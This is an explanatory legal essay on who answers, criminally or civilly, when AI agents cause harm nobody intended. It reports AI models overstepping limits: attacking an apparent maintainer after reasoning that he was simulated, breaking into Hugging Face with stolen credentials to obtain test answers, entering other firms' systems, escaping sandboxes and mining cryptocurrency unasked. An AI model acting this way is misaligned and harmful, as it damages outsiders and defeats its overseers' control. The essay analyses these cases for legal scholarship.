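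In the replays, the model often had one of the dispositions that make up knowledge, since it affirmed the fact when asked. But while working on the task, it often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses one might have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue.

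Abbott and Sarch give no rule for choosing between conflicting dispositions. A court could hold that the model knew the target was real, because it answered correctly when asked directly, or that it didn't know, because it acted on the assumption that the target was simulated. The model's continued attack doesn't settle the matter, since a human who knew his victim was real and didn't care would also have kept going.

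The case that the model acted with knowledge is even weaker for the original incident. Without the added information, its answers did not usually describe the attack as harmful, even when it was asked. Recklessness is more plausible. In one replay, the model wrote that a real person was active in a discussion it planned to use, but then discounted the concern because the setup was "presumably staged". If it did something similar in the original run, it went ahead despite being aware of the risk.

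The evidence of insufficient regard is stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, and when it held back, the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, tried to deliver the code in 1 per cent of samples, and the reasons it gave for stopping were mainly harm or the limits of the task. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Even so, a system that can recognise an attack as harmful but stops mainly when it is difficult fits Abbott and Sarch's description of culpability quite well.

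Much of this evidence is what the models wrote about themselves, which the researchers had no clear way to verify. Abbott and Sarch thought that experts might need to testify only in broad terms about how a type of AI works, but they conceded that investigating its intent could be prohibitively difficult or expensive. In this case, even a government laboratory with access to the model's full written reasoning got conflicting answers about what the model knew.

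### Nearby humans, innocent owners and the meaning of punishment

Abbott and Sarch argue that some harms, whether caused by a company or an AI, will involve no individual guilty enough to punish. They are answering the objection that, even if a court could find an AI guilty, some human is always behind the crime and the law should punish that human instead. The same objection is made by critics of corporate punishment, who say that behind every oil spill there is an inspector who missed something or a manager who cut corners. Abbott and Sarch reply that a good legal system does not criminalise every momentary lapse of attention, because the police would then have to pry into every part of working life.

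That is a good reason not to punish the humans, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing anything else. The law could treat the remaining harm as an accident and compensate the victims. Punishing a corporation at least gives its managers and shareholders a reason to fix its procedures. Abbott and Sarch can make the same case for punishing AI only by arguing that it would deter the people around it.

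But deterrence is hard to reconcile with fairness to innocent owners. Mulligan worries about an owner who loses a unique or very expensive robot because it did a small amount of harm that nobody could foresee. Abbott and Sarch answer that most punishment hurts innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and that courts could limit the damage by ordering a program to be corrected instead of destroyed. However, their deterrence argument relies on developers and owners losing money, so protecting them from loss also weakens deterrence.

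It is also doubtful whether deleting a program is punishment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and Abbott and Sarch assume that an AI can't find anything unpleasant. They reply that the word "normally" leaves room for unusual defendants. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but his sentence was still a punishment. They also suggest that an AI may have interests in a thin sense, as a plant has an interest in water, although some philosophers insist that only beings with beliefs and desires have interests that count. They think a third reply may be stronger, which is that a court might convict an AI, and so condemn what it did, even if the court can't punish it.

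### The alternatives they prefer

Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI because the drawbacks would be too great and other measures would do nearly as well, not because any of these objections rules it out. An AI would need legal personhood before a court could convict it. That personhood might consist entirely of duties, but they fear "rights creep", in which the AI gradually acquires rights as well. American companies, for instance, have won rights to spend money on political speech and to claim religious exemptions. The comparison is imperfect, because the Supreme Court justified the religious exemption as protecting the company's owners, and an AI might have no owner. Abbott and Sarch also worry that if the state held machines accountable as it does humans, people would trust them too much. And some programs, such as those running on a blockchain, might be very hard to shut down.

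Abbott and Sarch would begin with modest new offences for humans. An "AI Abuse Act" could criminalise malicious or reckless uses of AI, and perhaps also failing to design, test, train, deploy and monitor a system responsibly. But they reject making it a crime to build any system that could foreseeably do some kind of serious harm, because most of the internet's early developers would have been guilty.

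Since offences based on individual fault do little about Hard AI Crime, Abbott and Sarch also propose a *Responsible Person* for each AI. Registering one for every system would be a heavy burden, so they lean towards a default rule. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The law would give this person duties of care and supervision, and breaching them negligently or recklessly would be a crime. They also consider strict criminal liability, perhaps with fines only, but they have "serious reservations" about it and are not convinced that the problem is big enough to justify it.

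Without strict liability, the scheme would leave no one guilty if the Responsible Person fulfilled every duty and the shopping program still bought something deadly. Abbott and Sarch seem willing to accept this. They think convicting careless Responsible Persons would provide much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI, but Ungless and colleagues cite Mulligan's reply that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from a different source.

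Abbott and Sarch generally prefer civil law to criminal law for harm by AI, and they turn to it for compensation. The Responsible Person could pay damages, and strict liability is less troubling in civil law because it does not make anyone a criminal. Alternatively, a tax on owners, developers or users could pay for a compensation fund. The United States already has such a fund for the rare people injured by vaccines, who don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

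Much of this caution rested on how rare the problem was. Abbott and Sarch wrote in 2019 that there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes, and they argued against costly measures without evidence that such crimes were common, though they allowed that this might change as AI did more. The July 2026 attack shows that an AI can now do serious things that nobody ordered. It may not have been a Hard AI Crime, though, because there was a human failing behind it, whether or not that failing was grave enough for a criminal charge. AISI had chosen to leave internet access on, and it admits that it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as the models improved. If Hard AI Crimes do become common, that will strengthen the case for Responsible Persons and compensation funds at least as much as the case for convicting machines.

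## Whether developers or deployers should answer for crimes that no one intended

The attack during AISI's test failed, but other AI models have broken into real companies' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

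No one at either company had told a model to attack an outsider. A person who did the same things on purpose would probably have committed a federal crime.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most basic offence is to intentionally access a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtain information from it.

Most of these elements are easy to find in the Hugging Face case. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the models used stolen credentials. The models also obtained information by taking test solutions from the company's production systems. If a court treated the models' conduct as OpenAI's, the physical elements of the offence would be met.

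It is hard to show that OpenAI acted "intentionally", because its staff wanted the models to attack the targets in the test, not Hugging Face. Respondeat superior can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but no employee seems to have intended the break-in. The models were plainly trying to get in, but the law has no settled rule for attributing a machine's aim to its owner.

Cohen and colleagues try to get round this by using another part of the Act, which they say has "a built-in recklessness standard". It applies to someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. They may be right, but recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the offence doesn't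 cover a company that was merely reckless about whether its models would gain access.

Their best-known precedent has the same limit. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and brought many of them to a halt. He had not meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required intent only for the access, and he had written the worm to enter computers he had no right to enter. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case about a Porsche software update that unintentionally damaged a car. The company had likewise chosen to send the update to the car, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's computers.

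The answer might change if somebody at OpenAI saw what was happening and let it continue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference matters because ignoring a sign may be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

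The Act also lets victims sue for their losses, but only if somebody has violated it, so these claims face the same problem. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do such harm.

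### A missing offence or missing fault

There are two reasons why nobody might be guilty of a crime here. One is that nobody behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, which is the situation Matthias had in mind. The other is that somebody took an unjustifiable risk, but no offence covers it. A legislature can create an offence to cover that kind of risk in future cases. But a new offence wouldn't make anyone in the first situation blameworthy, so it would punish people who did nothing seriously wrong.

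Which of these describes OpenAI depends largely on what its staff foresaw, and there is quite a lot of evidence that they could have foreseen something like this. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that one focus of the job had been what happens when models can hack through the infrastructure they run on. Earlier in 2026, a researcher had challenged an Anthropic model to break out of an isolated system, and it went beyond the challenge by finding a way to the wider internet. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to and its test environment was not supposed to allow it.

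The California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Recklessness depends on what people knew at the time, however, and the complaint also says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times before they killed a neighbour in San Francisco. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and California's Supreme Court later said that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. Knoller had seen the warnings herself, and OpenAI would be in a similar position if it knew about the 80 escapes before the test, but not if it discovered them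 afterwards.

OpenAI has a defence even if its staff did see the risk. The company reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability accurately, which is a sensible aim, and it ran the test in an environment meant to contain them. Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from proper conduct, and *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that every major laboratory has the same problem. Common practice is a partial defence at best. As Krook explains, English negligence law protects professionals who follow a practice that responsible colleagues accept, but only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks OpenAI was an ordinary company cutting corners when it disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly.

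On this evidence, negligence looks fairly likely and recklessness is an open question. The case against Anthropic is weaker. It had told its models that they had no internet access, and it blamed a "misconfiguration" when they did. A company can't consciously disregard a connection it doesn't know about, although it may be negligent not to check.

So in the OpenAI case, at least, the obstacle to prosecution may well be the lack of a suitable offence. Hacking law depends unusually heavily on intentional access. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a prosecutor could have considered a homicide charge based on recklessness or gross negligence, without having to prove that anyone meant to enter the hospital's network. Indiana prosecutors were able to try Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, although the jury acquitted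 the company.

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not seem to report any criminal charges over the July intrusions. In a June executive order, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", but that wording most naturally describes a person using AI as a tool.

The civil cases have moved faster. In September an AI safety group sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop its agents from hacking again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group claims OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended a break-in.

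### The human nearest the machine

In the July cases the developer was also the deployer. When the two are different, the deployer is often closer to the harm and easier to charge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

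The charge had some basis, because her job was to watch the road and she wasn't watching it. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the decision to rely on them to do so is the company's. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, discusses a rule under which a supervisor with a legal duty to intervene could be liable for failing to do so. She warns that the rule works only if the supervisor has meaningful control over what happens next, which passive monitoring can undermine.

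Janneke de Snaijer found that Swiss law holds surgeons responsible for surgical robots to an unreasonable degree while also requiring them to use new technology to improve their work, according to *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024).

By contrast, under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A company has to take responsibility for the car's continuing safety, and regulators can fine it if it fails. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, can be a crime. The Act would not have protected the driver in Tempe, though, because a car that needs somebody to watch the road does not count as self-driving under it.

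No comparable rule exists for software agents. A shopkeeper who sends an agent to check a rival's prices can't watch every step without defeating the purpose of having an agent, but no law says he may stop watching. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, hiring people online to do the physical work. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is guilty, because neither intended or foresaw the scheme.

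### Strict liability

Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The user chose to run the agent and stood to gain from it. A rule that ignores intent would also give users a reason to be careful about which agents they run and what they ask them to do. He suggests borrowing from Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does.

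But that Act deals with civil claims, not crimes. Krook also admits that his test would probably reintroduce foreseeability, since a user can't know that an agent is dangerous if it has never behaved dangerously before. The test is close to negligence if it depends on what the user could have known, and it lets courts convict careful users if it doesn't.

Krook would extend the rule to the people an agent hires, whom he calls "taskers". But he also points out that when the user is anonymous, the tasker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the tasker responsible. Strict liability would make that easier, and it seems a poor rule for someone who bought a backpack for a stranger without knowing what it was for.

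His case for strict liability is stronger for developers, who know more and can do more about the risk. He would limit it to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to a whole society, economy or infrastructure, and he compares it with the strict liability of chemical manufacturers for pollution. But he acknowledges that developers have worked on safety for years and their safeguards can still be bypassed, so the rule might punish them for failing to do what nobody can yet do. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but would probably fall short of systemic harm.

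### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, tries to make criminal liability depend on fault without requiring anyone to have intended the harm. He models this on the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

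In Slabe's version, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, such as testing. The company could then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions. At a trial over the Hugging Face attack, the court would examine how OpenAI contained and monitored the models, and nobody would need to argue about what the models intended.

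Slabe's proposed offence fits the July cases better than any existing offence does. Making the company prove its own care also has a good practical basis, because the company has the evidence. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The drawback is that a court could convict a careful company that kept poor records. Slabe calls it a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. It also differs in an important way from its British model, failure to prevent fraud, which requires a fraud and therefore a person with a guilty mind, where Slabe's version requires a harmful event instead.

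A simpler reform would treat the AI as if it were an employee. Slabe attributes this idea to the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would count an AI's conduct as the firm's own when the firm controls the AI and benefits from it, and would infer the firm's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that patterns may be hard to prove, and that respondeat superior ignores the quality of the company's safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, more modestly propose using a system's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of the choices people made in building it. That evidence might expose a developer who had quietly designed a system to break into computers, but it can't show intent when no one intended the crime.

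A harder problem for Slabe is disclosure, because a company that expected a prosecution might decide not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions by looking for them, and two of the victims would not otherwise have known. Slabe could reply that a company which never reviews its own tests will struggle to prove that it took reasonable precautions. That is a fair answer, but it would be more convincing if the law also required companies to report such incidents and gave them some credit for finding them.

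Written records have a similar drawback. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to lower a safeguard, since a careful risk assessment can help defeat a claim of recklessness. But the same assessment can prove that the company knew about the risk.

### Punishing the danger, or tolerating it

Slabe's offence applies only after harm has occurred. Sachoulidou considers punishing the danger itself, for example by making it a crime to release an AI system that can go on learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the release caused any particular injury, which would help when hundreds of people worked on a system and nobody can fully explain what it did. For the July cases, though, the offence would need to cover testing as well as release.

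Sachoulidou counters this with the doctrine of permissible risk. Societies allow cars and nuclear plants because they are useful, accepting that some danger remains even when everyone takes proper care. On this view, a person harmed by an AI may have suffered a misfortune that the law tolerates. She doubts that lawmakers can yet say how much risk from AI is acceptable, but she worries that endangerment offences would hold back useful learning systems and criminalise too much. She favours regulation, with criminal law in support.

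The doctrine of permissible risk protects developers only while they follow the state of the art. Sachoulidou says the law should reconsider its tolerance of the risk once people can no longer trust the precautions. Events in July 2026 gave people a reason to distrust those precautions.

### Leaving it to civil law

Gless and Whalen-Bridge would mostly avoid using criminal law in these cases. They prefer strict licensing of self-learning robots and compensation without proof of negligence, and they would not punish people merely for developing and selling such machines. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Slabe summarises with some sympathy, would make AI developers strictly liable for damages, as keepers of wild animals are. Abbott and Sarch also lean towards civil liability, because it doesn't make anyone a criminal.

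Slabe replies that a court awarding damages only moves money from one party to another, without declaring that anyone did wrong. Civil law also often relies on the victim to sue, and Hugging Face didn't. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company but did nothing for the next victim. States can fill some of that gap by suing. California is asking for a court order against OpenAI, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, so a civil court may be able to impose much of what Slabe wants from a criminal one, though it can't impose the public condemnation that comes with a conviction.

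### Laws that compare the AI with a human

Legislators have started to ask whether an AI's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, but so far only to identify dangerous events, not to decide who is guilty. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. These include a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. To qualify, the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

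Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty, but the law does not make it guilty of the murder or theft. The law also did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. According to KQED, the duty to report covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

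The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). What happened to Hugging Face appears to fit that description.
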